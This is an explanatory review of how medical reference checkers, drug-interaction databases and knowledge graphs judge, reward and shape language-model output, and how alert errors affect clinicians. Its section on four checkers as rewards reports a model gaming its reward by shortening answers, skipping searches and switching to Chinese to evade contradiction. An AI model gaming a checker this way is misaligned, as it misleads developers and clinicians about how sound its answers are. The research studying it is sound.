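The overall scores of individual hospitals ranged from 24.2 to 100 per cent. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores. In 2024, one group of 16 hospitals with the same record system and rule base had scores from 26 to 89 per cent. Hospitals can raise the minimum severity or evidence grade for interaction warnings, change how far a dose must exceed the recommended one to trigger a warning, and turn off duplicate warnings for whole classes of drugs.

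The full product missed half the wrong-route orders because its editors had left out unlikely scenarios. Hospitals did better partly because many don't rely on warnings to prevent these errors. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is usually fatal if a doctor injects it into the spinal fluid, so some hospitals have order menus that offer only injection into a vein. These menus also prevent the error in orders that software drafts for a clinician to sign, if the software has to use them.

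Two of the five researchers worked for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span and stands to benefit from the conclusion that hospitals' settings are to blame. With every warning switched on, clinicians would also see a great many that don't matter, which the 94 per cent score doesn't reflect. These unimportant warnings are the main reason hospitals switch warnings off.

A vendor's test of its rule base is therefore a poor guide to the warnings that a particular hospital will get. A checker that sends a model's draft orders through the hospital's own prescribing system inherits every local setting, so an order that passes in one hospital may produce a warning in another hospital of the same group.

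### Scoring language models against a database

Several recent studies have graded language models against interaction databases. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the drug lists of 101 intensive care patients in Bursa, Turkey. They compared its answers with those of the interaction checker in UpToDate, a commercial reference for clinicians. UpToDate grades interactions as B (no action needed), C (monitor), D (consider changing the treatment) or X (avoid). They asked the model for grades D and X only, and it returned 726 alerts.

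| UpToDate's grade for the pair | Alerts from ChatGPT-5 | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| X, avoid | 21 | 3% |
| D, consider changing the treatment | 59 | 8% |
| C, monitor | 262 | 36% |
| B, no action needed | 35 | 5% |
| No interaction listed | 349 | 48% |

If UpToDate is right, only 80 of the 726 alerts (11 per cent) were serious enough to report. The model also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate grades as D.

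The paper's headline sensitivity of 69.8 per cent and specificity of 52.4 per cent are based only on whether each system chose D or X in the 84 patients for whom both reported something serious. They don't measure how well the model detected interactions. The paper seems to have swapped two of its measures, because UpToDate's grade was D for 54 of these patients and ChatGPT-5 agreed on 44, which is a sensitivity of 81.5 per cent. The paper also reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which can't be right if 84 of the 101 had at least one. The counts of individual alerts are more informative, though these slips are a reason for caution.

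Nearly half the alerts concerned pairs that UpToDate doesn't list, but commercial databases can do worse when one is scored against another. Of the 582 pairs that Lexicomp listed for the prescriptions Shareef and colleagues studied, 347 (60 per cent) aren't in Micromedex and would count as made up if Micromedex were the answer key. For Drugs.com, the figure would be 445 of 598 (74 per cent).

The same is true of severity ratings. Of the 377 alerts on pairs that UpToDate does list, ChatGPT-5 graded 315 (84 per cent) too high. Micromedex rated 65 of the shared pairs as major, but Lexicomp gave at most 17 of those the same rating. By Lexicomp's standard, Micromedex graded at least 74 per cent of the 65 too high.

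This doesn't justify all of the model's extra alerts. The databases listed every interaction, however small, while the researchers had told ChatGPT-5 to report only serious ones, so its alerts should have matched the databases more often. It gave an average of 7.2 alerts per patient, and the patients took an average of 8.2 drugs. It also reported a serious interaction for each of the 17 patients for whom UpToDate listed none. A model that reports serious interactions this often is of little use to a busy intensive care unit, even if some of its extra alerts are right.

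The study can't show how many of the 349 ChatGPT-5 alerts missing from UpToDate were correct, because no one judged the disputed pairs. Ceylan and colleagues acknowledge this and call UpToDate a comparator rather than a gold standard. They also excluded intentional combinations, such as several blood pressure drugs taken together, from UpToDate's interactions. If ChatGPT-5 flagged those combinations, the 349 may include those alerts.

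Benchmarks built from a database have the same weakness. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tests models on 2,443 simulated consultations, each containing a risk from a database of 28,781 interactions and 6,725 contraindications. The models often failed to account for the risk, especially when the conversation only implied it. This finding is plausible and matters for visit notes. But if a question depends on a risk that only one database lists, a model can lose marks for an answer that another database supports.

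Pharmacist review reduces this problem. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,259 questions on 14 common types of prescription error. The questions came from pharmacy references, and experienced clinical pharmacists reviewed them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did best, though newer models have since replaced them.

Scores against different answer keys can't be compared. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* reports that GPT-4 agreed with Micromedex on 81.4 per cent of questions about drug safety in kidney disease. The lower score found by Ceylan and colleagues is not evidence that models have become worse since then, because they used a different database, different patients and a much harder task.

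### What does a disagreement show?

When a model and a database disagree about a drug pair, the model may be wrong, the database may have a gap, or the two may use different thresholds for a serious interaction. Checking other databases helps to tell which. If three databases advise against a combination that the model recommends, the model is very probably wrong, but if only one of the three lists the interaction, the disagreement is weak evidence against the model.

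A developer could build an answer key from the drug pairs on which all the databases agree. In the prescriptions that Shareef and colleagues studied, only 39 of the 1,143 pairs would qualify if severity had to match as well. Such a key would be reliable, but it would omit most of the drug pairs that patients take. Pharmacists would have to judge the rest, which is expensive, although they could start with the pairs that at least one database advises against.

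For each order, a checker in daily use could return "contradicted" only when the database advises against the combination, and otherwise show the grade and the database's name. With a single verdict, a clinician can't tell whether the warning rests on a strong consensus or on one company's editorial policy.

### Conditions that never reach the codes

Rules that link a drug to a diagnosis also depend on the diagnosis being recorded in a form that software can use. In 8,555 intensive care stays (29.9 per cent), Du and colleagues found a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for a condition that was visible in the laboratory results but missing from the diagnosis codes. The signs included creatinine above 2.0, which suggests failing kidneys, bilirubin above 2.0, which suggests liver trouble, and low platelets or haemoglobin.

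A rule that reads only diagnosis codes gives no warning in any of these stays. Du and colleagues tested a language model by giving it the ordinary record and PrimeKG's full list of contraindications for a drug, then asking whether the drug was contraindicated for the patient. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.783 when the codes revealed the condition and 0.483 when they didn't. The model had the relevant contraindication in both cases, but without the revealing codes, its input didn't show that the contraindication applied to the patient.

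Adding the laboratory results and radiology reports raised the model's balanced accuracy from 55 to 75 per cent when a radiology report mentioned the condition, but only from 56 to 64 per cent when the model had to infer it from laboratory values. An ordinary rule with a numerical threshold is better suited to checking laboratory values, because it can test whether creatinine is above 2.0 without interpreting anything. Many hospitals don't have such rules working. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) reports that 112 American hospitals detected an average of 52 per cent of the simulated orders that were unsafe given a laboratory result, and 32 per cent of those that were unsafe given a diagnosis.

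Even a sound rule can fail if the patient's record is incomplete or out of date. Medi-Span, for example, has rules against drugs that harm a fetus, but Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in the patient's problem list. If a woman's pregnancy appears only in a doctor's note, a model could draft an order for a harmful drug without triggering the rule.

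A warning based on PrimeKG doesn't prove that the doctor made a mistake, so the 29.9 per cent is not an error rate. Du and colleagues' prescribing data suggest that many of PrimeKG's contraindications are too broad. They compared the odds of receiving a particular drug in patients with and without a condition. For drugs that PrimeKG lists as treatments for the condition, the odds were about three times as high in patients who had it. If doctors generally avoided the drugs that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated, the odds ratio for those drugs would be well below 1. It was about 1.13, almost the same as the 1.08 for drug-condition pairs with no listed relation.

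Sicker patients receive more drugs of every kind, which probably pushes all these ratios up. Even so, doctors are unlikely to be ignoring real dangers on this scale. Some entries are plainly wrong, as with fondaparinux, and others are too strict, as with vancomycin. A checker that read the laboratory results and applied PrimeKG as it stands would have detected the hidden conditions in all 8,555 stays, but it would also have raised an unknown number of false alarms about them.

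### What a rule leaves out

Most interaction rules advise how to use two drugs together. In the study by Shareef and colleagues, monitoring was the recommended action for 66 per cent of the interactions listed by Micromedex, 71 per cent of those listed by Lexicomp and 81 per cent of those listed by Drugs.com. Prescribing one of these pairs is a mistake only if the prescriber fails to order the monitoring, so a checker has to look for the monitoring orders as well as the drugs.

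Ignoring dose causes a similar problem. Suppose a model writes, "Continue digoxin at half the previous dose, now that he is taking amiodarone." This follows the advice in the rule. But if the rule triggers whenever both drugs are present, the checker flags the sentence just as it would flag a plan that leaves the dose unchanged. Shareef and colleagues didn't analyse dose or route either, so some of their interactions may not have applied to the patients.

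Whether two drugs interact can also depend on the timing of doses. Calcium tablets reduce iron absorption if a patient takes both at once. Drugs.com advises changing the interval between doses, while Micromedex advises avoiding the combination. A medication list that gives "once daily" for each doesn't show whether the patient takes them together or twelve hours apart.

According to the Leapfrog Group's instructions for its 2025 test, warnings about excessive doses and wrong routes are specific to the drug and might appear for any patient. These warnings are useful when a dose is dangerous for everyone, but less useful when it is safe for most adults and unsafe for a frail woman with poor kidney function.

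Doctors sometimes have good reason to break a rule. *Examining variations in prescribing safety in UK general practice* uses indicators for risky prescribing and explains that doctors should generally avoid these patterns, but that there will always be justified exceptions. A rule base rarely records the justification, which is usually in the notes or known only to the doctor.

Apixaban with clopidogrel is a common example. Patients with an irregular heartbeat who have just had a stent, a small tube that holds open an artery of the heart, often need both drugs for some months, even though the combination raises the risk of bleeding. After that, most should stop clopidogrel. If a model copies both drugs from one discharge summary to the next for three years, the checker produces the same major warning as in the first week, when the combination was appropriate.

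## How does a checker with gaps change the model it checks?

When a checker only reviews finished text, a gap in its reference causes individual false alarms or missed errors. Developers also use checkers to change what a model writes. They can train the model with the checker's verdicts as a reward, use the checker to reject or repair outputs without changing the model, or use software to steer word choice during writing so that the text stays close to an ontology. In all these uses, a gap can bias the output toward statements that the reference confirms and away from true, useful ones that it lacks.

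### Rewards taken from a knowledge graph

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, software scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Many recent systems use a method called GRPO, which takes each answer's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. Only differences in score matter, so if all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from that question.

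Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, used a knowledge graph directly as a reward. They built a graph of lung disease with 59,038 entities and 164,308 relations, then used it to train models to diagnose patients from their records. Part of the reward is a mark for the final diagnosis. Another part scores the model's reasoning against the graph:

$$R_{\text{graph}}=\frac{N_{\text{sup}}+0.5\,N_{\text{partial}}}{\max(N_{\text{claim}},1)}$$

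$N_{\text{claim}}$ is the number of claims in the reasoning, $N_{\text{sup}}$ the number that the graph fully supports, and $N_{\text{partial}}$ the number it partly supports. A true claim with no entry in the graph adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator.

Suppose a model explains a lung infection in four claims, and the graph contains three of them. In the fourth, the model identifies the cause as *Mycobacterium abscessus*, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, but the graph has no entry for it.

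| What the model does with the fourth claim | Graph score |
|---|---|
| States it | 0.75 |
| Replaces it with a vaguer claim that the graph partly supports | 0.875 |
| Leaves it out | 1 |

The most useful version gets the lowest score. A model that cut its explanation to one supported claim would also score 1. The diagnosis score doesn't prevent this, since it depends only on the final answer.

Zeng and colleagues state that their graph isn't meant to be a complete ontology of medicine, so some true claims must be missing from it. In their tests, the reinforcement learning stage made almost no difference to diagnosis. The larger model's average score on 300 patient records went from 4.3575 to 4.3583 out of 5. Its accuracy on 250 exam questions rose by 0.4 percentage points, or one question, and its score for written answers about lung disease rose from 4.298 to 4.416. These scores don't show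 whether the model stopped making true claims that the graph lacks.

### Four checkers as rewards

The most detailed evidence comes from *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), by the group that built MedRAGChecker. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer medical questions. The model could search PubMed abstracts, textbooks and clinical reference articles, and each search returned five passages. The checker split each answer into claims and labelled each one as supported by the passages, contradicted by them, or neutral, which corresponds to "not covered".

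The reward for an answer was

$$R=r\,(1+\alpha\varphi)+P,\qquad \varphi=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\,p_k$$

- $r$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures mainly how closely the answer matches a reference answer. A smaller part of it rewards length, with full marks from 80 characters, about one sentence.
- $\varphi$ is the average verdict on the answer's $K$ claims. For each claim, $s_k$ is 1 if the checker labels it supported, 0 if neutral and −1.5 if contradicted, and $p_k$ is the checker's confidence.
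- $\alpha$ is the weight on the checker. It was 1 in the main tests.
- $P$ is a penalty of 0.5 for an answer without the required formatting tags, or 0.3 for one shorter than 50 characters.

An answer with $r=0.4$ and two supported claims, each with a confidence of 0.9, gets a reward of 0.76. If the model adds a third claim that is true but absent from the passages, and $r$ stays the same, the reward falls to 0.64. If the checker instead wrongly labels the third claim as contradicted, also with a confidence of 0.9, the reward falls to 0.46. With the same $r$ and confidence, an answer with one supported claim or ten would also get 0.76.

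Ji and colleagues compared four checkers and kept everything else the same. The first was Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, whose verdict was the label it gave the highest probability as its next words. The second was PubMedBERT, a much smaller model trained to sort pairs of clinical sentences into the three labels. The third used GPT-4o-mini to extract the claims and Meditron to judge them. The fourth used GPT-4o-mini for both, with a prompt that discouraged neutral verdicts.

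The researchers tested the trained models on 1,479 questions from four sets: 87 from the same sources as the training questions, 674 about medicines, 618 yes-or-no questions about biomedical research and 100 from consumer health pages. The last column of the table shows how close the model's answers are in meaning to reference answers, as measured by BERTScore.

| Checker used as the reward | Claims supported | Similarity to reference answers |
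|---|---|---|
| Meditron | 0% | 0.599 |
| PubMedBERT classifier | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o-mini to extract, Meditron to judge | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o-mini for both | 86.1% | 0.591 |
| None (the model before training) | – | 0.538 |

Meditron labelled more than 97 per cent of claims as neutral. With $\varphi$ at about zero, the checker had no influence on training. Yet GPT-4o-mini labelled 80.1 per cent of the claims in the resulting model's answers as supported, so Meditron had failed to detect support that was there.

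Part of the cause was a gap the software created by cutting the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which left only a sentence or two. Allowing 768 tokens raised the share of supported claims from 0 to 35.7 per cent. Extracting the claims with GPT-4o-mini raised it only to 37.5 per cent, and replacing Meditron as the judge produced the rest of the improvement.

### How the strong checker changed the answers

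Training with GPT-4o-mini as the checker partly taught the model to avoid being checked. Without safeguards, its average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130, which left fewer claims for the checker to contradict. When asked whether eating flakes of skin from psoriasis could cause prion disease, a group of fatal brain disorders, the model answered in one 85-character sentence that it might not, but advised against eating them. The checker found one claim and supported it, so the answer got a perfect score despite giving almost no explanation.

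Ji and colleagues tried to fix each problem as it appeared, but each fix led to another.

| Change to the training | What the model then did |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as the checker, no safeguards | Wrote answers of about 130 characters |
| Penalty for very short answers | Wrote about 216 characters, but made no search for 98% of questions |
| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | Searched for 96.6% of questions, but wrote only 141 characters |
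| Limits on searches and checks, set by the difficulty of the question | Wrote 64.4% of its answers in Chinese |
| Instruction to answer in English | Answered in English, with every claim supported |

The switch to Chinese probably worked because the checker's prompt was designed for English, so the checker was less likely to find a contradiction. The final version scored 0.601 for similarity, almost the same as the model trained with the PubMedBERT classifier, which needed none of these repairs.

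Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate checker trains a better model than a strong one. The shortcuts are well documented, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. They trained each version once, and they acknowledge that the gap between the moderate checker's model (0.600) and the strong checker's (0.591) is within the range of noise. Two versions in which the checker had practically no influence on the reward scored 0.576 and 0.605, a gap about three times as large. The ranking also reversed when they changed the checker's weight. The strong checker's model scored 0.547 to the moderate one's 0.531 at half the weight, and 0.584 to 0.545 at double the weight.

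BERTScore is also limited because it can give a high score to two contradictory sentences, such as one giving a patient's age as 70 and another as 60 (Mehenni, 2025, *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries*). The support figures are hard to compare because the paper isn't clear about which checker produced them. It gives 54.0 per cent for the moderate checker's model in one place and 80.1 per cent in another.

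A model can reach a high share of supported claims without taking shortcuts. When Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, was trained with the PubMedBERT classifier, 85.3 per cent of its claims were supported and its answers kept their normal form. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, Llama-3.1-8B left out the required answer tags half the time. A developer can't tell from a checker's accuracy alone how it will affect a given model.

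These checkers all compared claims with retrieved text, so applying their results to ontologies is an inference. A terminology that covers few of a model's claims would return "not covered" for most of them, much as Meditron returned "neutral". If the reward counts those verdicts as zero, the checker will have little influence except on subjects the terminology covers well, where it will push the model to say more of what is already listed. If the reward counts them as errors, training will directly discourage true statements that the terminology lacks.

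### Rewarding the steps or only the answer

A different reward avoids penalising extra claims. In *MedCEG*, Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave each training question a small graph of the evidence that leads to the correct answer, and rewarded the model for covering it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an explanation for each question, and three other models extracted relations from it to build the graph. The researchers kept the relations that at least two of the three models had found, then used software to trace back from the answer and remove any that did not lead to it.

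The reward has three parts:

$$R_{\text{node}}=\frac{1}{|V^*|}\sum_{u\in V^*}\max_{v\in V}\text{sim}(u,v),\qquad R_{\text{struct}}=\frac{|T|}{|G^*|},\qquad R_{\text{chain}}=\frac{|C|}{|G^*|}$$

$V^*$ is the set of entities in the question's graph and $V$ the set in the model's reasoning, so $R_{\text{node}}$ measures how well the model covers the expected findings. $G^*$ is the set of relations in the graph, $T$ the ones the model stated, and $C$ the largest connected group of relations in $T$. If the graph has five relations and the model states four of them, in two separate pairs, $R_{\text{struct}}$ is 0.8 and $R_{\text{chain}}$ is 0.4.

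This reward neither credits nor penalizes a true claim that isn't in the graph. The model therefore has no reason to shorten its answer, but it also has no reason to leave out a false claim. The reward favours one line of reasoning. A model gets less credit if it reaches the right diagnosis by another valid route, or if it explains why it ruled out the alternatives and those steps don't lead to the answer in the graph.

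Mu and colleagues measured part of this gap by comparing 1,000 of the model-written explanations with the published papers behind the cases. On average, the explanations contained 82 per cent of the key evidence in the papers. A model that cited the other 18 per cent would get no credit for it. Mu and colleagues also warn that a flawed graph could reinforce incorrect reasoning.

Training with the full reward raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on MedQA from 72.0 to 75.4 per cent. Performance collapsed when the reward used a more complete graph, containing all the extracted relations and not only those leading to the answer. The researchers suggest that too much supervision stops the model from exploring. If so, filling gaps in a reference won't always make it a better reward.

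Rewarding only the final answer instead creates a different problem. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter medical model on multiple-choice questions, giving it 1 point for each right answer and none for a wrong one. They found that it could choose the right letter after reasoning that was illogical or factually wrong. They call this false positive verification, because the answer passes the check even though the reasoning is bad. A random guess on a four-option question also gets the full point one time in four.

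In Mu and colleagues' tests, AlphaMed-8B, which its developers trained with rewards based on answers, had the same MedQA accuracy as MedCEG, 75.41 per cent. Three language models then rated the reasoning behind correct answers from both. AlphaMed scored only 0.98 for logical coherence, while MedCEG averaged 8.64 across all five aspects of its reasoning. In a check on 500 answers, 73.6 per cent of the three language models' ratings were within half a point of those from human experts.

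Adly and colleagues also had trouble with length. When they penalised overlong responses, the average fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465. The penalty controlled length but suppressed reasoning that the answers needed. No medical reference was involved, so the loss of detail in the four-checker study isn't unique to checkers. Any reward that favours brevity can lead a model to drop useful content.

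### When only one verdict is reliable

Many checks are reliable in only one direction. If a program fails a test, it contains a bug, but passing doesn't prove it correct. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this one-sided verifiability in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, where they measured the asymmetry on answers from a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Share of wrong answers caught |
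|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tests of computer programs (CodeContests) | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Basic tests of computer programs (TACO) | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Format and rule checks on logic puzzles | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| A language model looking for errors in maths answers | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats every answer the checker accepts as correct. On the logic puzzles, nearly three-quarters of the answers it rewarded would have been wrong, and the model could have learned whatever trick got them accepted.

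The method that Xu and colleagues propose, NOPO, learns only from rejections. For a group of $G$ answers to the same question, of which the check accepts $c$, the training loss in its standard form is

$$L=\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\ \text{rejected}}\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta\Delta_i}\right)$$

$\Delta_i$ is the difference between the log-probabilities of the rejected answer $i$ under the current model and under a fixed earlier copy. Training pushes hard against a rejected answer that is still as likely as before and hardly at all once the answer has become unlikely, and $\beta$ sets how sharply this pressure fades. If the check accepts two of eight answers, the weight $c/G$ is 0.25. If it accepts none, the weight is zero, because the group then has no accepted answer to show what the model should write instead.

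On coding, logic and maths problems, NOPO did better than ordinary training, which rewards every accepted answer. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 46.9 per cent of problems before training, 48.9 per cent after ordinary training and 52.9 per cent after NOPO. A problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. This is more lenient than clinical use, where a doctor usually sees one draft.

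The study did not test the method on medical text, but one-sided verification fits medical references well. An existence check against the ICD-10-CM list in force has the pattern that NOPO needs, since only its rejections are conclusive. A knowledge graph of treatments has almost the reverse pattern. Under a closed-world reading, which treats missing claims as false, learning only from rejections would be the wrong choice because training would suppress true claims that the graph lacks.

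Even if the code check is reliable, a model that learns from its rejections could omit more codes. The check never rejects a diagnosis left uncoded, so training the model to avoid invalid codes may produce more blank fields as well as more correct codes. A developer would need to count blanks as well as wrong codes.

### Rejecting and repairing outputs

A checker can influence what clinicians read without changing the model. The software may withhold a draft that fails, ask for another, or pick the best of several. Longer drafts are at a disadvantage even if everything in them is true, because each claim is another chance to fail.

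This example uses notes in which every claim is true, with the higher coverage (94.2 per cent) and the checker accuracy (95 per cent) from the earlier example. The assumptions are that a note passes only if none of its claims raises a flag, and that each claim passes or fails independently.

| True claims in the note | Passes under a closed-world reading | Passes under an open-world reading |
|---|---|---|
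| 1 | 89% | 95% |
| 5 | 57% | 79% |
| 10 | 33% | 62% |

At the lower coverage of 62.7 per cent, a note with ten true claims would pass a closed-world check less than 1 per cent of the time. If the system requests new drafts until one passes, the accepted note will tend to be short and about well-covered subjects. Redrafting doesn't change the model, but if the developer later trains it on the accepted notes, it will learn to write similar ones.

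Repair creates a more direct problem. Sending a list of errors back to the language model, as SG-LLM does, works well for a misspelled field name. But if the "error" is a true statement missing from the reference, there is nothing to correct. The model can delete the statement or replace it with something the reference contains, much as a forced choice of code led to forgotten tablets being coded as medication abuse.

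Selecting among a model's answers can still improve accuracy when the checker is good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a checker that can search medical texts several times before it judges a line of reasoning. A separate 7-billion-parameter model wrote up to 32 answers to each question, and a vote weighted by the checker's verdicts decided the final answer. Compared with the model alone, this raised accuracy by 23.5 per cent on MedQA and 32.0 per cent on MedXpertQA, a harder exam set. It needed an eighth as many sampled answers as earlier methods to reach the same accuracy.

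Repeated searching probably helps with gaps, because the checker doesn't have to reach a verdict after one failed lookup. But these were exam questions with one correct option, so a shorter explanation carried no penalty as long as the option was right. A discharge summary, however, can be accurate in every line and still omit the reason for a change in treatment.

### Steering the model towards an ontology

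Software can also intervene while the model is writing. *A Method to Automate the Discharge Summary Hospital Course for Neurology Patients* (2023) describes an early version, which lowered the score of any word on a banned list to keep inconsistent medical terms out of the summary.

Mehenni's thesis, which extends a 2024 paper of the same title by Mehenni and Zouaq, uses SNOMED CT to favour text rather than to ban it. The system goes through a patient's notes one concept at a time and asks a language model, for instance, to extract whatever relates to "electrocardiogram". The model develops several candidate answers in parallel, a technique called beam search. At regular intervals, the software scores the newest words of each candidate. One score rewards words copied from the note. Another rewards concepts that SNOMED CT uses to define the requested concept. The third is the hierarchy score:

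$$H=\frac{h}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}[b\in A(c)]$$

Here $b$ is the requested concept, $C$ is the set of SNOMED CT concepts that the software recognises in the new words, and $A(c)$ is the set of concepts above $c$ in the hierarchy. Each term in the sum is 1 if $c$ is a kind of $b$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $h$ was 3 in the main tests, so a candidate scores 3 if all its concepts are kinds of $b$.

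The formula depends on SNOMED CT having the right is-a relations. Suppose the system's question is about arthritis of the knee and the note records osteoarthritis of the knee. The September 2023 US edition lacked the is-a relation between the two, so a candidate naming the diagnosis would score 0 instead of 3. The software converts scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so the lower score makes the candidate about 20 times less likely, before the software blends the result with the model's own probabilities.

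Extra context lowers the score too, even when the ontology is complete. If a candidate adds that the arthritis followed a torn cartilage, half of its concepts are not kinds of arthritis and the score drops to 1.5. The score for copying the note may rise enough to offset this drop, since the detail is in the note.

The next step in Mehenni's system, pruning, removes content. To write a summary for a particular specialty, the software keeps a list of the 100 SNOMED CT concepts most typical of that specialty's notes and deletes extracted information that isn't linked to one of them. It also keeps concepts a set number of levels below those on the list. Mehenni's example is dilated cardiomyopathy, a weakening and enlargement of the heart, which stays in the summary because it is one level below cardiomyopathy. If SNOMED CT lacked that is-a relation, the software could delete the diagnosis, and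 nothing in the summary would show the reader that it had been removed.

Mehenni tested the steering step, before any pruning, on 5,005 notes from an intensive care database. A language model compared pairs of extracts and chose the one the note supported better. The table shows how often it chose the ontology-guided extract; 50 per cent would mean the two methods were equally good.

| Model writing the extracts | Against choosing the likeliest word each time | Against ordinary beam search |
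|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 58% | 54% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 60% | 57% |
| medicine-Llama3-8B | 60% | 48% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 81% | 63% |

Guidance helped in most cases, but the gains over ordinary beam search were modest, and one medical model did slightly worse. The definition-based score had little effect, probably because few SNOMED CT concepts have defining relations other than is-a. This is indirect evidence that gaps in the ontology limit guidance, since the software can't use relations that the ontology doesn't contain.

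The guided extracts were usually longer than the others, the opposite of what happened in the four-checker study. Sometimes the extra text was real content, as in one note where the guided method found a low-grade fever and infections at two surgical wounds for "disease" and both ordinary methods returned nothing. In another case, the guided method added a normal heart rhythm when asked for abnormal electrocardiogram findings. It also tended to write something irrelevant when the note didn't mention the concept, because the scores don't favour leaving an answer blank. So besides removing wanted text during pruning, an ontology can add unwanted text during extraction.

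Mehenni's other main measure was a classifier that estimated how well each summary fitted its specialty. A summary could score higher by leaving out an important diagnosis from outside the specialty. Neither measure counts missing facts. The instructions for judging relevance mention missing details, but the judge only picked the better of two extracts, and both could have left out the same detail.

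### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies measured how many true and important statements a model stops making because the checker's reference lacks them. They recorded answer length, the share of claims that a checker supported, and accuracy or similarity to reference answers. The closest evidence is in the four-checker study, where the models usually wrote 200 to 400 characters and the reference answers were more than 500 characters long. The missing text may include both padding and advice that patients need.

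To test directly whether gaps cause omissions, researchers could start with patient records for which clinicians have listed the facts that any good summary must include. They could then remove SNOMED CT's relations for one specialty, such as kidney disease, and train two copies of the same model, one with the full reference and one with the reduced version. If gaps do cause omissions, the second model should leave out more of the listed kidney facts than the first, but about as many of the others. Counting how often each model replaces a specific diagnosis with a broader one would show whether gaps also make the model vaguer. Researchers could use the same two references to test the other methods, in which the checker rejects drafts or the ontology guides the model's choice of words.

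## How do a checker's errors affect clinicians' trust?

If most of a checker's warnings are false alarms, clinicians learn to dismiss warnings without reading them, including the few that matter, and the checker becomes useless. A checker that marks sentences as supported could be worse than no checker, because clinicians may stop looking for errors that it can't detect, such as a daily dose of methotrexate that should be weekly.

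Very little of the evidence comes from checkers of model output. The closest evidence comes from medication alerts, which hospitals have used for many years, and from experiments that gave doctors wrong advice from an AI system.

### How often do doctors override alerts?

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it and go ahead with the order. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8 per cent of drug-interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

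Clinicians can be right to override an alert, since interaction databases disagree about which drug pairs are serious. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, which had already removed many unimportant warnings. Clinicians overrode 60 per cent of the alerts. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2 per cent of these appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. If those overrides were typical, roughly one alert in five was a valid warning that a clinician overrode.

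Other estimates vary widely. O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies in which 3.2 per cent of overrides were inappropriate and others in which more than 90 per cent were. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies covering many kinds of alert, reports that between 29.4 and 100 per cent of overrides were appropriate. Reviewers within each study agreed closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97), so the spread probably comes from differences in alerts, hospitals and criteria.

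An alert can also be correct but not worth showing. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, pharmacists judged most of a hospital system's alerts correct in content, but many weren't relevant to the patient. Irrelevant alerts annoy a busy doctor as much as false ones, so clinicians could stop using a checker even if it is accurate.

Doctors respond differently when an alert gives them new information about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Doctors accepted 63 per cent of 2,361 such alerts. They accepted 40 per cent when the patient had a record of an earlier drug of this kind, and 96 per cent when the patient did not. They probably looked beyond the alert to the patient's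 history and reasoned that someone who had already taken such a drug could take it again, which may or may not have been right.

The habit of dismissing warnings is usually called alert fatigue, a term researchers rarely define precisely. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found an operational definition in only one of 22 systematic reviews. They argue that a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, because doctors who were tired of alerts in general would override every type at a similar rate. In one study they cite, the rates differed by type, and interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. Those doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions, in which case making it clearer would help more than showing fewer alerts. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as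 a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

Low coverage makes this problem worse, because a closed-world checker raises more false alarms as coverage falls. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the closed-world checker with the narrower reference flagged 97 of the 100 errors, along with 364 true claims. If clinicians dismissed 79.8 per cent of its flags without regard to content, they would correct only about 20 errors. The open-world checker flagged 60 errors and 28 true claims. Clinicians would correct as many errors by acting on a third of its flags, and they might act on more, since most of its flags would be right.

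### What happens when hospitals remove alerts?

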